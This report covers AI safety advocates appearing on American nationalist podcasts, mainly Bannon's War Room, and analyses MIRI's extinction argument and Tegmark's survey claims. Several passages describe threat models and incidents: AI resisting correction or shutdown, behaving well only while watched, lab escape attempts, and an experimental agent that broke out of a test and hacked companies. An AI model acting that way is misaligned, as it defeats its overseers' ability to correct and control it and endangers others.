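# AI safety researchers and advocates as guests on nationalist podcasts and broadcasts

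## What are these shows, and what do AI safety guests come to say?

Since 2023, and mostly since mid-2025, people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control have taken that warning to podcasts and broadcasts of the American populist right. The populist right sees elites, including large technology companies, as opponents of the nation and its working people. Its leading outlet for discussing AI is *War Room*, the daily program of Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House. Some of the guests do technical research and others only campaign. The term "AI safety advocate" covers anyone who publicly argues for limits on AI because of catastrophic risk.

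### The extinction argument

In these debates, superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially every mental task. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, even when the makers mean well. The extinction argument is that a misaligned superintelligence could not be controlled and would probably kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on the subject for two decades, and its paper *The Problem* sets out the case in full. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote a popular version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also explains the argument in plain speech in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares 2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Carnegie's transcript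 is machine-made and may contain errors.

The argument starts with how companies make these systems. Engineers write a learning procedure and supply it with data and computing power, and the procedure then adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the output improves. The engineers understand the procedure but not the settings it produces. Soares compares them to an animal breeder who knows all about the pens and pairings but cannot read the DNA. With older systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the programmers knew what each line of code did.

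The second step concerns goals. Training strengthens whatever internal machinery produces good-looking behavior, and very different goals can produce the same behavior. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a chatbot whose training data fit two aims equally well, helping the user and getting the user to say it helped. Flattery serves only the second aim. Similarly, people evolved to crave sugar because sweetness once went with nutrition, and they still crave it in a world of junk food. MIRI distinguishes choosing the right goal from getting any chosen goal into the machine, and considers the second the deeper problem. On this view, developers cannot yet give a system even a badly chosen goal, nor can they inspect the system to learn what its goals are.

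Third, such a system becomes harder to correct as it becomes more capable. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which finds another plan when one is blocked, since every move serves winning. A machine that pursued long-range goals in the world as persistently would treat any attempt to change those goals or switch it off as an obstacle. It would do this even without a survival instinct, because it is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running. Testing is of limited help because a clever system can behave well while it is weak or being watched. Soares grants that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, and that the apparent escape attempts researchers have seen in laboratories may be role-play. But he worries about the first time an alignment method has to work, because failure would leave nobody able to try again.

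The last step in the argument is that nobody could stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals. MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and so do nearly two centuries of thinking in a week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but expects careful planning and very small machinery to avoid much of the delay. Conflict would arise because more energy, materials and control help with almost any goal, and humans need the same resources and might build a rival machine. Soares compares this to builders who destroy an ants' nest while putting up a skyscraper, without any feeling about the ants. Some economists' reasoning suggests otherwise, since even a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one. Citing what happened to horses after the automobile, MIRI replies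 that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trade than from force.

Even people who fear the outcome disagree about how much confidence the whole chain deserves. A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. MIRI's leaders put extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively and soon. MIRI also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, at 10 percent within twenty years and, on another occasion, at more than 50 percent. Some of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 41 percent overall, while reaching 90 percent requires more than 97 percent at every step. MIRI would object to treating the steps as separate, because it holds that most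 goals and most routes lead to the same outcome. A writer for Human Progress, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute, distrusts this part of the argument for its "seductive air of cool inevitability."

Political talk shows mostly look for someone to blame, and a guest who sticks to the argument has no culprit to offer. "The problem is not malice," Soares told Bateman. "The problem is utter indifference." The danger doesn't require the developers to ask for anything evil or stupid, or the machine to resent them. MIRI adds that it makes no difference whether the builder is a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Replacing a greedy chief executive with a patriotic one would therefore not help, and neither would building the machine before China does. This is why MIRI wants a worldwide halt, with governments tracking the hardware and confining advanced work to a few monitored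 sites.

### The programs and the rule of inclusion

In this report, a nationalist show is a podcast or broadcast whose hosts argue from populist-right, nation-first politics, regardless of what the guest believes or how large the audience is. Four programs fit this definition closely enough to discuss, though some fit it much better than others.

*War Room* is clearly a nationalist show. Bannon started it in October 2019 and broadcasts from a basement studio near the Capitol. *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025) puts its output at 22 hours a week, four each weekday and two on Saturday. In that NPR interview, Bannon described a "populist, nationalist revolution" and said that American citizens should come first in everything. He opposes illegal immigration and much legal immigration, wants confrontation with China, and would raise taxes on the wealthy. The show's website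 has standing sections on the border, the Chinese Communist Party, faith, and "Big Tech & AI." For years the show had a "transhumanism editor," Joe Allen, who has interviewed guests about AI on air.

The video version runs on Real America's Voice, a streaming, cable and satellite channel in Colorado owned by the businessman Robert Sigg. According to an early 2022 newspaper profile reposted by Election Law Blog, Bannon handed distribution to Sigg soon after the launch, and the show could reach as many as 8 million homes through Dish satellite. The arrangement mattered more once the large platforms had shut Bannon out. YouTube and Twitter banned him after he said in November 2020 that Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, and the FBI director Christopher Wray should be beheaded, according to ProPublica's *Twitter and YouTube Banned Steve Bannon*. The *War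 Room (podcast)* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki notes that in 2023 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, found the show to be a leader in false, misleading and unsubstantiated statements.

The show's audience is hard to measure. The show's website calls it the top political podcast in the world. In January 2021 Bannon claimed 29 million total downloads, but ProPublica pointed out that Apple's podcast app doesn't display download figures, so outsiders could not check. Pod Engine's *Bannon's War Room* listed 16,146 Apple ratings in October 2026, but that counts only people who left ratings. The show made the top ten in Radio Online's *TSL Power 50 Ranks Top Streaming Talk Shows of 2025*. That list covers a single streaming service, whose listeners are probably not typical, since its top show was *Ground Zero*, a program about the paranormal and conspiracies.

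The most careful figures are less flattering to *War Room*. SSRS's *Right Wing Podcast Power Shift* uses survey data to track the conservative podcasts that had the largest weekly audiences in late 2024, and *War Room* is not among the eleven it names. A podcast survey may miss people who watch by satellite or on the network's own stream, but that audience may be shrinking too. Raw Story's *Pro-Trump network turns to 'secret weapon' to avoid slump* (2026), which relies on NBC News, describes steep losses across conservative media and a plan by Real America's Voice to add dating and music shows.

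*War Room* makes more sense for guests who want to reach the people around the president than for those who want a large audience. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the show influential, and Bannon told Inskeep that Trump watches it, though Bannon is the only source for that claim.

Glenn Beck is the safer choice for audience size. His radio program airs on more than 300 stations, according to *The Glenn Beck Program* from WTAR, one of those stations. BlazeTV also carries it on weekday mornings. BlazeTV belongs to Blaze Media, which grew out of the network Beck founded. SSRS found that the podcast's weekly audience grew 11 percent between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Beck is the marginal case of the four because his nationalism is weaker. WTAR presents him as a defender of the Constitution, individual liberties and free markets, an older conservatism than Bannon's and less inclined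 to use the state against business. He is included because his company's treatment of AI shares the populists' suspicion of concentrated power. An essay in Blaze Media's quarterly magazine treats the whole fight over AI as one about whether power will be centralized, and discusses the fear that superintelligence might be "an evil god or antichrist."

*American Thought Leaders* is a program of long interviews on EpochTV, the video service of the newspaper *The Epoch Times*. Its host, Jan Jekielek, is a senior editor at the paper. According to FreedomFest's *Jan Jekielek* (2024), he also co-hosted a show with Kash Patel, whom Trump later made FBI director. Wilson (2021), in *Falun Gong-aligned media push fake news about Democrats and Chinese communists*, described the paper as aligned with Falun Gong, a religious movement in a decades-long conflict with the Chinese state, and as increasingly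 successful with the pro-Trump right. The program counts as nationalist chiefly because of its hostility to Beijing, and much less because of working-class economics. One recent guest in The Epoch Times' *American Thought Leaders* listing argued that the United States went to war in Iran because Iran had made itself "a Chinese weapon." Of the four shows, this is probably the hardest for anyone who proposes an agreement with China.

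*The American Conservative* is a small magazine that Pat Buchanan, a forerunner of Trump on trade and immigration, helped found in 2002 to oppose the coming Iraq war. Its origins are as nationalist as those of *War Room*, but its style is that of an opinion journal. Two of its staff, Harrison Berger and Joseph Addington, interviewed Soares for its video show, *TAC Right Now*.

The rule excludes many shows, including Joe Rogan's podcast and the British show *Triggernometry*. Both have large audiences and hosts who enjoy quarreling with the establishment, but the hosts do not argue from a nation-first program, so an appearance there shows little about how nationalists receive the message. The podcast of American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants economic policy to favor family, community and industry, comes closer to qualifying. Yudkowsky and Soares both appeared on it in *Is AI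 Really Going to Kill Us All?* Its politics overlap with the populists', but it is aimed mainly at policymakers, so it is better evidence of how guests talk to conservatives in general than of nationalist broadcasting.

This report covers the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), an annual gathering of nationalist politicians, writers and broadcasters, only where a meeting there led to a broadcast, but other events there can be instructive. At the 2025 conference, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a holy war on AI developers. A few hours later, he confronted a technologist named Sankar, who had just likened tech founders to the Founding Fathers. *Excerpts on AI* reproduces the scene, in which Miller told Sankar that the AI industry was largely "globalist, secular, liberal."

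### Populists and the tech right

Miller and Sankar were on opposite sides of a split in Trump's coalition. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with the president who want companies to build AI fast under light regulation. Bannon calls its leading figures "oligarchs" and their outlook "techno-feudalism," and he fell out with Elon Musk in the winter of 2024–25 over visas for skilled foreign workers. A year later the quarrel had moved to AI, and Bannon told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, that it was "the most brutal fight in Washington." Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative news site *The Daily Signal*, described the factions on *War Room*. According to Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, she said that one coalition around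 the investor Marc Andreessen wants faster development and three others oppose it: populists who fear for jobs, security hawks who fear Chinese influence, and family groups who fear what chatbots and deepfakes do to children. In May 2026 Axios reported that the prevailing view in the White House was still that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light.

The guests' message suits the populist side because people who know the technology are warning about companies that populists already distrust, and are demanding that governments stop those companies. The tech right could not agree to that without giving up its own program. But none of the three opposing coalitions on Mitchell's list formed around the fear of extinction. People worried about jobs and children can blame someone for the harm, and the security hawks worry about China, whereas MIRI argues that an American superintelligence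 would be just as deadly as a Chinese one.

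## Who has appeared, on which shows, and how did the invitations come about?

A few outsiders brought the fear of extinction from AI to these broadcasters. The table lists nine appearances on the four programs or with their hosts and staff, and the physicist Max Tegmark made four of them. The latest appearance with a firm date was in January 2026. The list is probably incomplete, because *War Room* broadcasts so much that a ten-minute segment is hard to find.

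| Date | Guest and affiliation | Show and host | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably 2023 | Tristan Harris, Center for Humane Technology | *Glenn TV*, episode 276; Glenn Beck | Episode on the dangers of AI |
| 4 June 2025 | Max Tegmark, MIT and the Future of Life Institute | *American Thought Leaders*; Jan Jekielek | General interview, no obvious news event |
| By early September 2025 | Nate Soares, MIRI | Interview with Joe Allen of *War Room* | Shortly before the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
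| Early September 2025 | Geoffrey Miller, University of New Mexico | Interview with Joe Allen of *War Room* | Miller's talk at NatCon |
| Undated, probably autumn 2025 | Nate Soares, MIRI | *TAC Right Now*; Harrison Berger and Joseph Addington | The new book |
| 22 October 2025 | Max Tegmark | *War Room*; Steve Bannon | Release of a statement against superintelligence |
| Late 2025 | Max Tegmark | *The Glenn Beck Program*; Glenn Beck | The same statement, which Beck had signed |
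| Date unclear | Max Tegmark | *War Room*, episode 4898; Steve Bannon | Unclear |
| 8 January 2026 | Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates* | *War Room Battleground*, episode 922, part of Bannon's operation | Unclear |

Some dates are inferences. The evidence for Harris's appearance with Beck is a garbled repost of the show's notes on AIPressRoom, which has an episode number but no date. The notes are tagged "ChatGPT", so the episode came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 2023 is a fair guess. Blaze Media (2025) gives no day for Tegmark's interview with Beck, but Beck urged his audience to sign the October statement, so the interview took place in the last ten weeks of the year. Tegmark once joined Bannon and Allen on *War Room* on the same day as an event with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. This may be one of the two *War Room* appearances in the table, or a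 third.

### The gaps

There is little record of such appearances before mid-2025. Harris, a former Google ethicist, seems to be the only guest of this kind to have appeared with any of the four hosts in 2023, and there is no clear record of anyone doing so in 2024. Harris also appeared on mainstream conservative radio in 2023. Kilmeade (2023) discussed ChatGPT and TikTok with him in *Tristan Harris*, a March episode of his talk show that aired the view that AI development was moving recklessly fast. In August, a film and a video presentation featuring Harris prompted Hewitt (2023) to interview him in *Technologist Tristan Harris On "The Social Dilemma," "The A.I. Dilemma*. Both hosts are conservatives, but neither argues from Bannon's kind of nation-first politics.

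No AI safety researcher or advocate appears to have been a guest on Tucker Carlson's show. This is the most surprising absence, because the show would meet the definition of a nationalist show and advocates would obviously want to reach its audience. When Carlson devoted an interview to AI on 10 September 2025, his guest was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In the transcript on The Singju Post (2025), Carlson opens by asking whether ChatGPT is alive, and Altman says no.

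Carlson still voiced alarm about AI in a May 20 episode with the podcaster Shawn Ryan. According to Sportskeeda, he said AI was "already at this point beyond human control" and credited conversations with people involved in it. He also said that AI's lying to its creators suggested consciousness. Ryan disputed that inference, and the extinction argument does not depend on it.

Megyn Kelly's show is a borderline case, because Kelly is on good terms with much of the populist right but her program is closer to general conservative talk than to Bannon's daily campaigning. According to StationLM, Harris appeared on the show on 29 April 2026, in an episode that also covered violent threats against Trump. The Megyn Kelly Show's *Tristan Harris on Why Giant AI Companies' Rush to Market* lists a new documentary, *The AI Doc*, among the topics.

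All of these shows are American, so the table is not evidence about nationalist broadcasters in other countries. Joe Allen has been a guest on *Hearts of Oak*, a podcast whose audience overlaps with Bannon's, but he appeared as a *War Room* personality, not as a safety researcher.

### Researchers, advocates and sympathetic academics

The guests differ widely in expertise, though a host can introduce any of them as an expert. Tegmark is a physics professor at MIT who also studies AI, and Soares runs a research institute. Both can speak with some authority about whether engineers understand the systems they train. But on air they acted more as advocates than as researchers. Tegmark's institute had organized the petition that Beck promoted, and Soares had a book to sell.

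Harris and Shapira are professional advocates. Harris co-founded a nonprofit focused on the social effects of technology, and Shapira's podcast is mostly arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. They are skilled at explaining other people's technical work to the public, which may be more useful on a talk show than having done the work themselves.

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, is a former organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. There is no clear record of him as a guest on the four programs, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and lobbying, asked him who could organize conservatives on the issue. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he recommended Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally before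 the Capitol riot of January 2021.

Miller belongs to a different group, academics who share the fear but work in another field. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* records that his NatCon panel was titled "AI and the American Soul." He is a psychologist, so his training is little help in judging whether anyone can control a superintelligence. He may know more about how to persuade people, and he could address the conference as someone who took its values seriously. Listeners would do better with Soares on whether the extinction argument is sound, but they might learn more from Miller about whether a conservative could believe it.

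The table contains nobody who had recently left a leading AI company, although such a person might impress these audiences most. The closest case is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *One on One* (Markey, 2026) introduces Coxon's interview on Fox News anchor Bret Baier's podcast, where he warned of a threat to humanity's existence. Four days later, Axios reported that Coxon, Sanders and Bannon would appear at the same Washington event for "pro-human" AI. Coxon is not in the table because Baier's podcast is mainstream conservative news, and sharing a platform with Bannon, though a political act, is not an interview on his show.

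### Joe Allen's beat

*War Room* was ready for these guests largely because of Joe Allen. He had worked for years as a touring concert rigger, earned a master's degree in theology at Boston University, and written about the evils of technology for outlets on the far right and the far left. In 2021, while Allen was living in a van, Bannon's producer invited him onto the program. Bannon soon hired him to cover technology.

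Allen's subject was transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits. He thinks it is common among the people who run Silicon Valley. He told Transformer that it should trouble Christians in particular, because it sets human invention above God's creation. When asked on Hearts of Oak what a transhuman editor does, he joked that constant screen time had more or less made him a cyborg.

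Because of Allen's odd job, *War Room* had someone following AI before ChatGPT made it a political subject. He already suspected the industry of wanting to replace human beings, so a scientist who came to warn about superintelligence didn't have to explain to him why the subject belonged on a populist show.

Allen published a book on transhumanism, *Dark Aeon*, in 2023, and afterwards interviewed the AI critic Gary Marcus and debated the futurist Max More. His interests seem to have moved closer to those of the safety movement during 2025. His April conversation with Pageau (2025), *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, dealt mostly with myth, power and the ambitions of people like Elon Musk. By August, he was discussing the conservative case for AI regulation with Wright (2025), and whether fear of China should outweigh fear of AI. The interviewers may partly explain the difference,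 since Pageau is a Christian artist and Wright writes about foreign policy and evolution.

Allen, however, calls the pessimists "doomers" and told Transformer that he was never persuaded AI would lead to collective ruin. He thought their warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if they were exaggerated. He was the *War Room* figure most open to these guests, and his interest in the political potential of their argument was enough to get them an interview.

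The number of bookings Allen made himself is uncertain. He interviewed Soares and Miller, and he was on air with Bannon for at least one of Tegmark's interviews. Bannon said in the fall of 2025 that Allen was going to every conference he could and meeting people. Miller's interview came about that way, after Allen and others in conservative media followed up with him about his NatCon talk.

During 2025 Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run CAIS, and Allen says they began discussing a joint organization that summer. Staff at safety groups started posting about him in their group chats. By the end of the year, people in the field who wanted to reach Bannon knew to ask Allen.

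That channel changed when Allen left the program after five years to help start Humans First, a campaign group that CAIS incubated, as Spitfire News reported in the spring of 2026. The last firmly dated appearance in the table is Shapira's, on 8 January. Appearances did not end with Allen's departure, though, because he returned to *War Room* to promote the new group's tour.

### Why the appearances cluster from mid-2025

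Allen had been at *War Room* for about four years before the cluster began, so his presence alone can't explain the timing. One change in the summer of 2025 was in Congress, where Republicans had put a ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's large tax and spending package.

The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* opens with a phone call between Mike Davis and Bannon at eight on a Monday morning, as the Senate fought over the bill. Davis, a lawyer for Trump who heads the advocacy group Article III Project, wanted to take over the first hour of that day's *War Room* to attack the moratorium. "We have to go in hard on this thing," he told Bannon. Bannon considered it a huge request, but the show exists to get viewers to pressure Republican lawmakers. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill.

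Davis was not an AI safety guest, and his call concerned a clause in a bill. But the fight gave *War Room* a concrete target, and scientists who think the industry is dangerous are useful to a host trying to beat it in Congress. The White House and its allies tried to revive the ban at the end of the year, which kept the subject current through the months when most of the appearances took place. The fight does not explain every appearance. The Epoch Times' *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025) came out on June 4, weeks before Davis's call, and its description emphasizes the race with China and does not mention state laws.

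Safety organizations had their own reasons to look beyond their usual audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction seriously. The money put sympathetic people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it did much less to change public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships.

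Populist anger at the companies offered a way around that problem. Ben Cumming, who runs communications at Tegmark's institute, told the paper that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader fighting for the same thing. He said this in April 2026, after most of the interviews, so his remark is better evidence of how the institute came to see these hosts than of why it first approached them.

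Advocates who want to reach conservatives still need to give producers a timely reason to book them. Soares and Yudkowsky's book provided one in September 2025, and The American Conservative presented its interview with Soares as a conversation about the new book. The publicity was aimed at politicians as well as ordinary readers. A few weeks after publication, the Spitfire News reporter rode in a Washington metro car near Congress that was covered in advertisements for the book.

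Open letters work similarly, and the host can also sign them. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Tegmark appeared on *War Room* the same day. Beck had already signed the statement when he interviewed Tegmark and recommended its cause.

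Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser were among the more than sixty Trump allies who signed the May 2026 letter asking the president to have AI systems vetted before release. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level." An advocate who goes on Bannon's show after that is meeting a political partner, which probably makes an invitation easier to get and hard questions less likely.

Publicists may also help arrange appearances, though the only specific allegation concerns a later case. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One said the firm had also booked Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had said he was not working with outside organizations. Smith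 (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, repeated the allegation the next day on the conservative site RedState.

Pirate Wires blames Coxon for stirring up a "panic," so it is not a neutral source. Even if its sources are right, they describe September 2026 and do not show that a firm arranged anything on *War Room* a year earlier. Authors and campaigners commonly hire someone to book interviews, but this matters more in Coxon's case because he had denied having help.

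## What did Max Tegmark tell Steve Bannon's audience, and what did Bannon make of it?

When the physicist Max Tegmark appeared on *War Room* on 22 October 2025, Bannon had already signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence that Tegmark's institute released that day. Joe Allen, the show's correspondent, also took part, and the automatic transcript swaps the two men's names. Lines under Allen's name mention MIT students and a young son, so they must be Tegmark's. No official recording has turned up to confirm the exact wording, so it is safer to paraphrase the interview than to quote it.

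### Tools, drug makers and Sam Altman

Tegmark told Bannon's audience that AI tools are welcome but that superintelligence is not a tool. He explained the distinction more fully about a week later on public radio, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He said that tools are by definition things people can control, and that most people want tools that would cure cancer or eliminate traffic accidents. In his view, AI companies are trying to build a new and smarter species.

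On Bannon's show, this distinction lets a listener oppose the companies without opposing medicine or American industry. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for Tegmark's institute, 83 percent of US adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts. Tegmark can encourage that hope, which a campaign against AI in general would have to talk people out of.

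Tegmark defines a tool by whether people can control it, but his institute defines superintelligence by how able it is. A system could be very able and still obedient, or mediocre and disobedient. The extinction argument is supposed to connect the two definitions by showing that nobody could control a system that was able enough. Someone who hears only that superintelligence is not a tool hears the conclusion of that argument but not the reasoning behind it.

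Tegmark argued that AI companies, like drug makers, should have to produce evidence that their products are safe before selling them. Regulators then wouldn't have to wait for people to get hurt. He has made the comparison to other audiences too. *Town Hall*, Digital Watch's summary of a panel on AI ethics, reports that he called for binding safety standards like those other industries already meet.

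Drug regulation is an odd model to offer Bannon's followers, since Bannon said Anthony Fauci should be beheaded. Conservatives are also more suspicious of expert guidance than most people. Bryson Gillette found that 29 percent of them trusted nobody on AI safety, compared with about 20 percent of all adults. But the comparison also works as a complaint about favoritism. Even listeners with a low opinion of inspectors can resent that ordinary businesses have to satisfy them while some of the richest companies in the world do not.

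To describe what AI's builders want, Tegmark cited an essay by Sam Altman about merging with machines. He used the same essay on public radio, where he objected to "some tech bro in San Francisco" deciding that Tegmark's two-year-old son would merge with a machine. This argument is about consent, so it would still hold if superintelligence were perfectly safe. It suited *War Room* especially well because Allen had spent four years warning the same audience about transhumanism.

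Altman's essay is thin evidence about the industry. It dates from 2017, according to Blaze Media, which reports that Tegmark also cited it to Glenn Beck. That was five years before ChatGPT, and Altman was one executive speculating about the future. There is better evidence that companies want to build superintelligence, since Meta and OpenAI have both said they intend to. The extinction argument depends on companies wanting to build it, whether or not they also want to fuse it with people.

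### What Bannon added

Bannon blamed the AI race on greed and the desire for power. He described the people behind it as a fringe that has the money, and warned that the technology could not be undone. Tegmark's other interviews show how far he shares each of these views, but not what he conceded to Bannon on air.

Tegmark only partly agrees that greed drives the companies. When Marco Werman, the host of The World, asked why they would want to build something so dangerous, Tegmark said he had known the chief executives for years, and that they usually tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable and that only they can build it safely. He didn't mention greed. On that account, the executives are in a race, and each justifies it by pointing to the others. Tegmark does think money matters, and in 2026 he said that the biggest profits would come from replacing workers.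 If greed is the cause, putting better people in charge might be enough, but in a race even a conscientious executive keeps going, and only a rule that binds every company would help.

Bannon's explanation is probably the more popular one. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74 percent of adults were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies and 37 percent that it would end the human race. The gap disappeared when Bryson Gillette asked which risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, with 66 percent choosing extinction and 65 percent concentration of power. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the question, because people can agree that extinction would be an excellent reason not to build something without expecting it to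 happen.

Tegmark's views are closest to Bannon's on the subject of the fringe. He told Werman, whose listeners are a public radio audience, that the decision should not belong to "unelected tech nerds" in San Francisco who drink too much Red Bull, so he doesn't use this language only with populists. His institute's statement also makes democratic consent one of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

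Calling the other side a fringe is more awkward for Bannon himself, because some of the people he was attacking are in his own party. Bryson Gillette classed 16 percent of adults as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Two-thirds of that group were men, 22 percent worked in technology, and 47 percent were Republicans, which the pollster considered a Republican skew.

Asked whether people could just pull the plug on superintelligence once it exists, Tegmark said no, and compared it to trying to unplug a heat-seeking missile that is flying at your airplane. But he is not fatalistic. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so he thinks this is the perfect time for safeguards. He cites the precedent of human cloning, which scientists and the public decided they did not want even though it could have made someone a great deal of money. The precedent is encouraging but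 imperfect, because many countries and companies expect AI to give them power over their rivals, and none expected that from cloning.

Two weeks after the interview, Bannon was making a different complaint. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025), a clip from the *War Room* of 6 November, shows him calling the builders "completely and totally incompetent" outside a very narrow area of technology. He was angry that the country had bet its economy on them and that they might become a new aristocracy for MAGA. Media Matters is a progressive group that picks out clips to embarrass conservatives, so this one is not a fair sample of his views on AI. Still, it shows that he could easily attack the industry without mentioning the control problem. Tegmark's warning depends on the builders being competent in the narrow area where Bannon grants that they are, because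 otherwise they could not build a superintelligence.

Bannon had Tegmark back for episode 4898. The date and occasion are unclear, so the return visit suggests little more than that the two men stayed on good terms.

### The 95 percent claim

Tegmark said on *War Room* that less than 5 percent of Americans want a race to superintelligence and that 95 percent want to stop it. The figures come from the Bryson Gillette survey, which his institute published three days before the interview.

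The firm questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. It weighted the answers to match the national population and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks." They also read that critics warn of extreme risks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks.

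The table shows how respondents said each kind of AI should be developed. Most figures come from the pollster and the institute. The split between the first two rows for superhuman AI comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute. Figures marked "about" come from subtraction.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
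|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder, presumably unsure | about 4% | about 4% |

The 5 percent figure is therefore accurate, though "less than" is a slight stretch. The other 95 percent includes three groups who did not ask for a stop: people who were unsure, people whose answers the pollster could not place on either side, and about one adult in nine who would let companies develop superhuman AI the way they develop any other product. The share who did ask for a stop is 64 percent, and more than half of them would allow development once someone had confirmed that it was safe.

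The institute's wording made the slide easier. Its press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), appeared in October 2025, though the web page is now dated March 2026. It describes the 5 percent as supporters of the "current status quo of unregulated development," and Fortune (2025) repeated the description. But people who chose "normal business processes" are also content with something like the status quo, and counting them brings the figure to 16 percent. In the same release, Tegmark said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence." This is defensible if it means only that they didn't choose the fastest option. Wanting to stop the technology is a much stronger position, and he had no figure for it above 64 percent.

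Another question in the survey casts doubt even on the 5 percent figure. Respondents rated several approaches separately, and unrestricted development had the support of 52 percent of people who work in AI, 39 percent of technology workers, and 39 percent of those who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do. The low scorers made up 15 percent of the sample, so those among them who supported unrestricted development amount to nearly 6 percent of all adults. But the low scorers gave their strongest support to heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Some of them probably agreed with whatever the questionnaire proposed, which is a reason to be careful with the large majorities for regulation too.

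The institute emphasizes that better-informed people are more cautious. Of those who scored high on the test, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. The test itself partly produces this gap. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent people from shutting it down, and someone who follows safety researchers' warnings would do well on both questions.

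Even so, much of the survey supports Tegmark's position. About two-thirds of adults want superintelligence delayed or forbidden. Slow, heavily regulated development has the support of 73 percent, while only 12 percent oppose it, and heavy regulation was the most popular approach among both Republicans and Democrats. People against building superhuman AI now are ideologically much like everyone else. Tegmark could have accurately told Bannon's audience that a clear majority of the country agreed with them.

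### The same case on *Democracy Now!*

On 30 July 2026 Tegmark made his case on *Democracy Now!*, a daily news program of the American left. An incident at OpenAI prompted the interview. An experimental agent had broken out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other organizations. More than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had just asked the US government to support international efforts to create ways to slow AI development. *Democracy Now!*'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* is a rush transcript of the interview, but its speaker labels appear correct.

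Tegmark still demanded proof of safety, but he made the case in a more entertaining way. He imagined opening a sandwich shop in New York, where an inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell any sandwiches. He promises instead to release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots he doesn't know how to control, and the inspector has to admit that all of this is legal. He also cited thalidomide, a drug that caused babies to be born without arms and legs, as a danger that regulation had fixed.

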